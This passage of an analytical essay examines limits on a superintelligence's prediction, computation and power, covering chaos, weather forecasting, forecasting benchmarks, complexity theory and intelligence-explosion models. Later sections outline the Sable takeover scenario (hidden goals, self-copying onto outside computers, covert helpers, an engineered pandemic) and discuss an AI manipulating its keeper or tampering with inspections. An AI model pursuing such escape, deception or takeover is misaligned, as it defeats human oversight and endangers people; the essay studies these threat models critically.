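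A real AI would start with far more than three frames, because developers train AI systems on much of what people have written, including the results of experiments like Cavendish's. It might find a great deal in existing data that people have missed. Weather forecasting gives sceptics a reason for caution. One older estimate was that a system would need about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records to forecast the weather from past data alone, but AI models now do it well with about 40 years. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such estimates assumed the crude method of looking for a past day that resembled today, whereas neural networks learn a general rule. We can therefore be much more confident that nobody could infer something from certain data when the data lack the signal, as with the apples, than when a known method has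 failed to find it.

When the AI lacks the information it needs to make a prediction, it has to collect it. Existing data may not show how a newly designed molecule behaves in the human body, for example, or what a government has decided in a closed meeting. Finding out takes time and equipment, and might expose the AI.

### Pinball and the limits of foresight

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the world. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that this would require perfect measurements, which nobody can make. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until the prediction is useless.

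Heninger works out an example on the AI Impacts blog using a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm sit on a flat, frictionless board, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them, and the ball bounces from one to another. Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small sideways distance, *db*. The uncertainty grows as follows:

1. A ball whose path is off-centre by a distance *b* hits the disk at an angle θ, where *b* = R sin θ.
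2. An error of *db* in the path therefore causes an error in the angle of *d*θ = *db* / (R cos θ), which is at least *db* / R.
3. The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it came in, so the error in its new direction is twice as large, or 2*d*θ.
4. The ball travels at least a distance L to the next disk. By then it is off course by at least 2L × *d*θ, which is at least (2L / R) × *db*.

Since 2L / R = 5, each bounce makes the error at least five times larger. Heninger starts with an error of 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, about the width of an atom. After four bounces it is about 60 nanometres, and after eight it is 0.04 millimetres. After twelve it is 5<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, or 2.4 cm. This is larger than a disk's radius, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the next disk could miss it completely.

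The geometry is easy, so a cleverer player would gain nothing by thinking harder about it. Better instruments help, but not much. Someone who can locate the ball to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, down to the width of an atom, extends this to about twelve. A superintelligence with the best possible equipment would easily beat us at this game, but it still could not predict where the ball would be a minute later.

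Heninger says that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to do better than atomic precision, but this limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at one metre per second, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows a precision of around 10<sup>−17</sup> metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces. The limit on prediction is therefore higher than Heninger thinks, but the argument still holds, because a further ten-million-fold improvement in precision adds only ten bounces.

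Chaos alone would not stop a superintelligence from making plans, because people already make plans in the same chaotic world. Farmers don't know whether it will rain on a given day three months from now, but they still sow seeds, dig irrigation ditches and buy insurance.

An agent can sometimes reach its goal by avoiding chaos instead of predicting it. Heninger observes that professional pinball players mostly avoid the parts of the board where the ball moves chaotically. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* concludes that chaos puts no useful limit on what a superintelligence could do, since intelligence is mainly about steering events towards a goal. An agent can also make a system less chaotic. For example, a double pendulum normally swings unpredictably, but shaking its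 pivot fast enough can hold it upright.

Another commenter argues that chaos can make steering easier. If tiny differences have large effects, an agent that knows the system's state well enough can redirect it with a tiny push. This is true, but the agent has to keep measuring and pushing. Others in the discussion reply that a chaotic system soon stops doing what the agent wanted once the agent loses contact, and that people or machines with faster feedback could correct for its pushes. An AI that wants to steer human events therefore needs continuous access to sensors and networks, which defenders may be able to cut off.

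### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather is a more realistic test than pinball. Meteorologists have argued since the 1960s about how far ahead it can be predicted, and the traditional answer is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report, which found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days.

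The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that weather can be predicted only a finite time ahead, however good the measurements get. Errors in the smallest swirls of air grow fastest and then spread to larger ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. This finite limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. If errors always doubled at the same rate, there would be no such limit, because each halving of the initial error would add another five days. A 2019 study estimated that even a tenfold reduction in today's initial errors would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

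Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and traced the errors back through the network to see which changes to the starting conditions would have reduced them. Then they made those changes and repeated the process many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error on day ten by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

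Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the very weather being predicted. The experiment shows that GraphCast can track the real weather for almost a month if given the right starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim took this as a sign that the atmosphere itself is predictable for at least that long. Alternatively, the changes to the starting conditions may have partly made up for GraphCast's flaws. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

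*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, strengthens the alternative. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting conditions. A correction with only 1,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.004% of the model's size, cut the error on day ten by 71%. When they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the benefit to GraphCast from the new starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%. Some of the original improvement may therefore be overfitting, meaning that the procedure matched one particular month without finding anything true about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim now say this makes it less certain that their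 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

GraphCast and similar models may also be poor guides to how far ahead weather can be predicted, because they don't show the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions of the air. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems but not the rapid error growth they cause, which helps explain why the forecasts are so good. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days and shows no butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the version with one-hour steps continuously, small errors grew much as they do in physics-based simulations, and the forecasts were useful for only two days.

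A separate calculation puts the limit much higher. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* reports on work by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth, who note that sunlight constantly replaces the energy in the atmosphere. Sunlight has a random component at the quantum level, so once it has replaced all the energy, no trace of the original state remains to forecast from. They estimate that this takes about 129 days. This is an upper bound, and nobody knows how to get close to it. Estimates of the limit thus range from two weeks to about four months. Within that limit, a superintelligence could improve considerably on today's forecasts, but it could not know whether it will rain on a given day a year from now.

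Actual forecasts have since improved a great deal. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the season up to 6 September 2026, by as much as 30% at five days, and roughly matched them on storm strength. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the gain can amount to "an extra day of warning". That could save many lives, but it extends the forecast by only a day.

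AI models do worse with weather unlike anything in their training data. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* quotes a researcher who calls this a "warning shot" against replacing older models too quickly. A study that the University of Chicago describes in *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* found that neural networks could not forecast events beyond the range of their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note, however, that the networks can sometimes learn from a similar event in another part of the world. An AI's attempt to take over the world would also be unprecedented. A superintelligence might reason about new situations much better than a weather model, but it could not check its predictions about a takeover against earlier takeovers.

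### Elections, wars and individual people

To defeat humanity, an agent would mostly have to predict people. Researchers test this ability by asking AI systems and human forecasters for the probabilities of future events, such as election results, and waiting to see what happens. They usually report a Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

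One of the best-known tests, ForecastBench by Ezra Karger and colleagues, regularly adds new questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so an AI cannot have seen them in training. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which introduces a newer test, gives the 2024 results:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with outstanding records) | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.121 |
| Best AI models, shown the crowd's forecast on market questions | 0.122 |
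| Best AI models without it | 0.136 |

A forecaster who is equally confident about every question, and whose confidence is exactly justified, would score 0.096 if right about 89% of the time and 0.136 if right about 84% of the time. So the models were somewhat behind the experts, and they needed the crowd's help to match the public.

These scores are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, are more than two years old, and progress was already fast at the time. In a live tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than assigning 50% to every question. A year later, a group of twelve models did about as well as a crowd of 925 people over three months. AI may well have caught up with superforecasters since then, or may soon.

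It is unclear how much better than human forecasters a superintelligent agent could become. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) says that there is a limit to how predictable societies are, but that nobody yet knows where it lies. An AI can read far more than a person and update its forecasts faster, which should help wherever the relevant evidence exists. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the limit to be low enough that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. Markets pose a separate difficulty because traders who find a pattern exploit it until it disappears.

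AI Impacts also discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, while in the longer run everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains in chaotic conditions, but doubts that people with simpler AI tools could therefore compete with a superintelligence. It argues that good rules of thumb are hard to find, and that people do badly at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. It adds that the Swedish data might just show that chief executives need charisma.

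A superintelligence might try to manipulate its keeper by simulating the keeper's brain and testing what to say. AI Impacts argues that this wouldn't work well, because chaos among neurons can make a simulation diverge from the real brain in less than a second. This argument is more speculative than the pinball calculation, because neurons behave chaotically only in some conditions, and Heninger and Johnson say it is still partly unknown how much this affects the behaviour of a whole brain.

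Manipulation doesn't require a simulation either. As a commenter on their post notes, people manipulate one another all the time. A fraudster doesn't know what any particular victim will say next, but knows that a certain proportion of people will believe a given story. AI Impacts suggested looking at the most effective human brainwashing as a rough guide to what is possible, but had not done so.

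To outwit people, an agent has to predict better than they do, but not perfectly. A chess program, for example, can't predict exactly which move its opponent will make, so it searches for moves that leave it in a good position whatever the opponent does, and it recalculates after each reply.

The accuracy an agent needs depends on the structure of its plan. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, all of which must go as predicted, and the agent has a 95% chance of being right about each, independently of the others. The plan then succeeds with a probability of 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. If the agent is right about each step 84% of the time, this falls to about 3%. The plan in the story about the tone of voice has this structure. The boxed AI cannot correct anything after its first remark, so it needs something close to omniscience.

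An agent that can watch what happens and adjust its plan is in a much stronger position. The same is true of an agent that can try several plans at once, as MIRI expects. If it tried ten independent plans, each with a 36% chance of success, there would be a 99% chance that at least one succeeded. In practice the plans would not be independent, because people who discovered one would start looking for the others.

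People can also make themselves harder to predict. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses by rolling a die will win as often as they lose in the long run, even against a superintelligence. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post suggests that agents could protect themselves by basing decisions on random numbers that an adversary cannot influence. For example, inspectors could choose at random which data centres to visit and when. An AI could then work out how often inspections happen, but not when the next one is due, unless it tampered with the random numbers or read the inspectors' email.

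## What do physics and computation theory rule out?

Measurement errors and chaos limit what an agent can predict, and other limits apply to what it can compute and build. Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and in support they list six kinds of limit: fundamental physics, the pace of real time, the difficulty of manipulating matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic. They give no figures for the physical limits. Figures matter because a limit a million times beyond current technology constrains an AI much less than one it would reach next year.

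### Light, energy and matter

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. A signal to the opposite side of the Earth and back therefore takes at least 0.13 seconds. For a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, like the scientists in MIRI's imagined nation, that is like waiting 22 minutes. An AI spread across several continents would have to work more like an organisation than a single brain to use its full speed.

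Computation also takes energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, this is

1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

A modern AI chip uses very roughly 10<sup>−12</sup> joules for one arithmetic operation. This is hundreds of millions of times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. Each operation involves many bits, so the gap is smaller than that, but engineers have a lot of room for improvement. Two other limits are even further away. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation at about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for each kilogram of computer. The Bekenstein bound caps storage at about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits for a one-kilogram ball with a radius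 of ten centimetres.

Moving matter is harder. Genewein and colleagues point out that building things takes time and energy, and that some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically unachievable with finite resources. This is a problem for Urban's claim that a superintelligence could arrange every atom in the world as it liked. Most of those atoms are deep inside the Earth, and pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take at least 2.2 × 10<sup>32</sup> joules, which is all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 40 million years. This limit refutes Urban's claim, but it doesn't make anyone safer, because a pandemic or a war would need only a tiny fraction of that energy.

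Genewein and colleagues similarly say that the limits they list "do not easily allow for making predictions" about particular feats, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. For example, we can know the minimum energy needed to erase a bit without knowing how many bits a computer would have to erase to find a cure for ageing.

### The most intelligent agent possible

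Universal AI, the theoretical endpoint that Genewein and colleagues describe, is an upper bound on intelligence itself. It relies on a scoring system by Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, both co-authors of the study. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, each with its own way of giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

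AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and initially considers simpler ones more likely. It updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule as it makes observations, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can compute K(μ) for every μ, a limit closely related to the halting problem. Computable approximations improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily.

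Even AIXI would not be omniscient, because it starts out ignorant and has to learn by trial and error. It is the best agent only on average, so a specialist could beat it at a particular task. Yampolskiy defines AGI as a system that can learn anything learnable. That describes something close to AIXI, so no real machine could meet the definition.

### Why more computing power may not help much

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If this continued for a decade, AI developers would have ten billion times as much. What they could do with it depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*:

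| Steps needed | What ten billion times more compute allows |
|---|---|
| *n* | A problem ten billion times larger |
| *n*² | A problem 100,000 times larger |
| *n*³ | A problem about 2,150 times larger |
| 2<sup>*n*</sup> | About 33 more yes-or-no choices |

The last row describes an AI that plans by checking every combination of yes-or-no choices. Each further choice doubles the number of combinations, so considering 33 more choices takes 2<sup>33</sup>, or about 8.6 billion, times as much compute. In chess, with around 30 possible moves each turn, the extra compute would let an exhaustive search look fewer than seven moves further ahead.

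Heylighen calls planning for every obstacle "physically uncomputable", because this kind of growth would make a systematic search impossible even if every particle in the universe were processing information. This is weaker than the claim that AIXI is uncomputable, because a big enough computer could in principle finish any finite search.

In another of Heylighen's examples, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible 500-word answers to a question. A computer with the mass of the observable universe, running at Bremermann's limit since the Big Bang, would have completed only about 10<sup>121</sup> steps. The argument therefore rules out checking every possible answer, but it doesn't rule out finding a good one, as chatbots routinely do.

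Heylighen argues that language models can ignore irrelevant possibilities only because they have absorbed human values along with human knowledge. An AI forced to maximise a single goal would lose this filter and again face too many options. The weak point is the claim that an AI needs humane values to tell what is relevant. Chess programs find promising moves although winning is their only goal. Most of them rely on shortcuts that don't work in the open world, as Heylighen would reply, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a harmful goal in the open world.

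### When a good answer is enough

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, responds to the argument that computational complexity will keep AI from becoming very powerful. One version comes from the writer Ramez Naam, who supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers could then design a mind only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as those designers. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so self-improvement would stall.

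Gwern replies that the calculation limits the AI to the computing power its designers had. Better code or specialised chips can also make one machine thousands of times faster than another, even if difficulty grows at the same rate for both. Complexity results usually concern perfect answers to the hardest cases, which people rarely need.

The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. It is hard in general, but researchers have found the best route for a case with 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, where the number of possible routes has about eleven million digits, they had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length by 2007.

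Genewein and colleagues agree that theoretical limits may be "somewhat vacuous in practice". To rule out a useful ability, researchers would have to show that a problem is hard to solve exactly and has no good approximate solution. They know much less about which problems have good approximate solutions, and for many problems the only way to find out may be to look for approximations and test them.

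An approximate answer is useless for breaking encryption, because a nearly correct key decrypts nothing. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. If a conventional computer at room temperature erased just one bit per guess, trying them all would take as much energy as nearly three trillion Suns give off in their lifetimes. However, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and a quantum computer would need far fewer steps. An attacker can also avoid the mathematics. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has done so, including stealing keys and intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them.

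### Some assumed limits have fallen

Many limits on computation are only hypotheses, which researchers believe because nobody has found a faster method. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two of the best known. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. The second hypothesis was that no method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network could reduce the exponent below 3.

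The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm behind both results and verified the main results with the proof assistant Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had earlier tried similar approaches without success, then simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

These improvements are tiny. All else being equal, the number of steps for 3SUM would fall by a factor of *n*<sup>0.0008</sup>, which is about 1% for a list of a million numbers. The work would be halved only for a list of around 10<sup>376</sup> numbers. In practice, the more complicated method would probably be slower on any list that a computer could store.

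The results matter more for what they show about such limits. Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard, by showing that a faster method for those problems would also give a faster method for 3SUM or shortest routes. Links of this kind can also turn one algorithm into another, so the new method speeds up a range of problems at once. Mathematicians had also proved that certain kinds of algorithm could not beat the old exponents. Those proofs still stand, but the new algorithm is of a different kind.

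The discovery does not speed up the search for yes-or-no values that satisfy a long list of conditions, a problem known as CNF-SAT. Brute force takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, as in the last row of the table. Genewein and colleagues do mention AI-produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that even a restricted version of the problem requires exponential time. If one of them is correct, it could matter much more than reducing an exponent by 0.0008, though any resulting method might still be too slow to use.

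The most famous open question in this area is P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Quanta Magazine still described it as open on 3 December 2026, in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. Most experts expect the answer to be no, but a no would limit human brains as well as machines. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that robots wouldn't have to solve such problems quickly to defeat humanity; "they'd merely need to be smarter than us" and have better rules of thumb.

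### Waiting for experiments

The need for experiments may slow a superintelligence down more than any limit proved by a theorem. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012. If thinking takes up 90% of a project's time and experiments take up 10%, even an infinitely fast thinker will need a tenth of the original time, unless it can run the experiments faster, do several at once or manage without them.

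Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated how much intelligence helps when every idea needs a test. An agent becomes more capable by testing hypotheses one at a time. Its intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β it picks the most useful hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of choosing a useful one is

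β + (1 − β) × *r*.

Each test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is. Luuk mainly compared an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) with a superintelligent one (β = 0.9). If every hypothesis is useful, both agents always choose a useful one, so intelligence makes no difference. If almost none are, the superintelligent agent is up to 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times faster.

In the easiest scenario, the superintelligent agent needed 12 steps and the ordinary agent needed 22, so the superintelligent agent was 1.8 times as fast. When Luuk added three dead ends for every real possibility, it was 7.5 times as fast, because it needed only 13 steps while the ordinary agent wasted far more time and needed roughly 98.

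The ratio reached 8.9 in a scenario representing physical experiments, where each test took 100 times longer than in the digital version. But even an agent that always made the best choice needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in the digital version. Luuk concludes that stories of a fast takeover face a dilemma, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when there are many wrong ideas to avoid, and testing even the right ones takes time in the physical world.

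The general point is sound, but the figures of 1.8 and 7.5 are not forecasts. The maximum of nine follows from the values of β that Luuk chose, and the ratio reached 55 when the weaker agent had a β of 0.009. The simulated agents also can't design a more informative experiment or learn by reasoning alone, which are two of the main advantages one would expect a superintelligence to have. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out learning by reasoning, and that progress could be fast in purely digital settings, where a test may take a fraction of a second. An AI searching for flaws in software would face much less delay than one developing a new drug. Others argue that existing knowledge is enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case an AI might not need new experiments.

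### Where an intelligence explosion would level off

The same kind of delay affects AI research. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*'s example, an AI's breakthroughs come faster and faster, so that infinitely many fit into 90 days. Ord proves that this can happen only if the generation time, meaning the time each round of improvement takes, shrinks towards zero fast enough. If no breakthrough can take less than a day, the AI makes its first 21 in about 80 days and then one a day, reaching 30 by day 90. Progress could still be extremely fast if each breakthrough were large enough, but it would remain finite.

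Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out while the slower ones continued.

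Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Burtsev defines a number R that compares how much each improvement helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. When R is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. However much work researchers or machines do, the effects can grow no faster than a rate of

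ln R / τ,

where τ is the length of the cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, they can at most double every six months. As easy discoveries run out, R can fall below 1 and end the self-amplifying phase, although a major scientific advance could start another.

Ord describes one plausible course for an intelligence explosion. Growth speeds up as machines take over the research and shorten the cycle, then continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then levels off. Growth might stop at the limits of intelligence, where even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could lose a game that favors its opponent. It might also stop much earlier, at the best performance that silicon chips or neural networks can achieve, or because the training data lack information about some skills. Energy could also limit growth, since the solar system has only one star and expanding beyond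 it would be slow.

Ord warns that people discussing an intelligence explosion sometimes assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. An explosion that stopped earlier might still produce an AI far more capable than humans. But explosions could end at different levels, so we could not infer what the AI could do just from knowing that one had happened.

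## Would greater intelligence give it enough power to defeat humanity?

Even if we knew exactly how good an AI was at every kind of intellectual work, we wouldn't know whether it could defeat us, because that depends on how much power its abilities would bring. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a philosophical study of AI and power, distinguishes "power to", the ability to get things done, from "power over", the power one party has over another. For example, a surgeon has the power to remove a tumour, while the hospital's director has power over the surgeon.

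Greater intelligence most directly increases an AI's power to do things, but to defeat humanity, an AI would need power over people who were resisting it. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the race to build superhuman AI rests on the idea that "intelligence = power", and each competitor expects to be the one who holds that power. Arguments that superhuman AI would lead to catastrophe often rely on the same equation.

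### Speed, copies and new technology

MIRI argues that AI won't stay near human level for long after reaching it. In about a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started from scratch and was stronger than any human player within three days. MIRI expects AI to surpass human scientists too, partly because electronics are so much faster than neurons. Developers can also sometimes make an AI bigger just by connecting more chips, whereas the birth canal limited the size of human brains. And they could run many copies of a capable AI at once.

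MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic of Bostrom's book, argues that speed alone would be enough to worry about. Like MIRI's introduction, it imagines a group of fast AI scientists, but these think a million times faster than people and do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. The reply compares this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. Such a person could conceivably dominate the world they arrived in.

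But the time traveller brings the technology along. Someone who arrived in the year 1000 knowing how a rifle works, but without a rifle, would need good steel, precise tools and willing helpers to make one, and the local lord could have them killed before they had built it. MIRI's fast scientists would start in much the same position, because they could design a great deal in a day but would need somebody to build it.

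The reply concedes that people would find it easier to monitor an AI that had to build something like a massive particle accelerator, but adds that we shouldn't rely on such obstacles. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how likely the AI would be to win.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book tries to show how an AI could get from thinking to building. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide, explains that the main scenario begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. Without its plot, the scenario makes roughly this argument:

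1. Training gives the AI goals that its developers didn't intend, and they don't notice because they can't read its reasoning.
2. The AI gets copies of itself onto computers that the company doesn't control.
3. It acquires money and human helpers, many of whom don't know they are working for an AI.
4. It causes a global pandemic. The survivors need AI to develop treatments and replace lost workers, so they give it more computers and more authority.
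5. Robots take over the jobs that keep the AI running.
6. The AI becomes far more intelligent, no longer needs people, and uses up what they need to live.

Sable, the AI in the scenario, begins with hardly any power. At each stage it uses a skill to gain a resource that makes the next stage possible. The argument is weakest at the middle stages, where the AI has to do a lot in the world without being caught while it still depends on people who could stop it.

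AI in Context made a 40-minute video version of the story. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the book also gives Sable several capabilities that the most powerful models lacked when the video was made, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. It says models could plausibly gain these capabilities within a few years.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would follow this path, so showing that one of the six steps would fail wouldn't refute their book. MIRI says that "predicting the specifics of what an ASI would do seems impossible today". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a game against a strong chess program, where you can't predict the moves but can be confident that you will lose. But that confidence comes from the many thousands of games that such programs have won. There is no record of conflicts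 between humanity and a superintelligence, so confidence about the outcome has to come from an argument about power.

### Elephants, mice and Stone Age geniuses

Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence would bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom notes that a relatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the physical world. Davis replies that a much larger increase took place before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence's relation to us to be like ours to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but have never ruled them.

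MIRI answers that a machine's advantages in speed and memory could be far larger than any gap between two mammals. Evolution would have had trouble producing such advantages, so we can infer little from their absence in nature. This is a fair reply to the elephant example, but it also weakens a comparison MIRI makes in the same reply, that an AI could have a decisive advantage over us without being all-powerful, just as we have one over chimpanzees. If differences between animals are a poor guide to the difference between people and machines, so is our advantage over chimpanzees.

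Davis also says that running faster only saves time, because a slow machine can do anything a fast one can, given enough time. MIRI is right that this misses the danger. In a conflict, an opponent who can do a year's thinking in a morning has a real advantage, even if you could eventually have had the same ideas.

In response to the main objection, MIRI says that Davis attributes too strong a claim to Bostrom, unless "intelligence" means a certain kind of power, in which case the claim is trivial. Bostrom cares about intelligence because it can solve practical problems and shape the future, and MIRI thinks the word suits that ability well enough. But this makes power part of the definition of intelligence, as MIRI's own definition of superintelligence does, and leaves open whether present methods would produce such a system. For example, an AI that excelled at mathematics and programming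 might be mediocre at winning allies.

Davis distinguishes intelligence from power, and therefore recommends controlling the power grid and nuclear weapons with conventional programs whose behaviour engineers understand very well. Governments already have to protect these systems from human saboteurs, and Davis thinks protecting them from AI would not be very different.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes two ways greater intelligence could let AI defeat humanity. An AI might destroy humanity quickly, either because it was extraordinarily intelligent or because a mind only slightly better than ours could find some highly destructive idea. Or AI systems might gain control gradually because they were better than people at acquiring money and influence.

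Grace doubts that human power comes from individual intelligence. People share what they discover, and the discoveries accumulate. A Stone Age genius might have had to struggle all day to get water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. So an AI more intelligent than any individual would not necessarily be more powerful than a society.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which takes the danger very seriously, largely agrees about the source of human power. It says our cognitive abilities let us transform the world collectively when we use them "in the context of the culture and technology we inherit and create". The disagreement is about how much of this inheritance an AI would share. It would get a lot of the knowledge from its training data, but it wouldn't automatically get the factories, bank accounts, legal rights or people's trust.

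Grace also argues that people who don't trust an AI may refuse to work with it or let it own things, which would hold it back however intelligent it was. In addition, Grace argues that AI agents may have only a modest advantage over people who use AI tools that have no goals of their own. The usual argument also leaves out how much thinking hostile AI would contribute compared with everybody else, which is an empirical question. A single AI as capable as the best human scientist would add very little to the work of millions of scientists, but a hundred million copies would add a great deal.

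### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) base their outlook on the difference between capability and power. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control. They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say the concept has "clouded our ability to reason clearly" about advanced AI.

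For Narayanan and Kapoor, the property that matters is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have far more of it than people did ten thousand years ago, although our brains have hardly changed, so tools and institutions must account for most of the difference. AI is another such tool, so the right comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent than those people.

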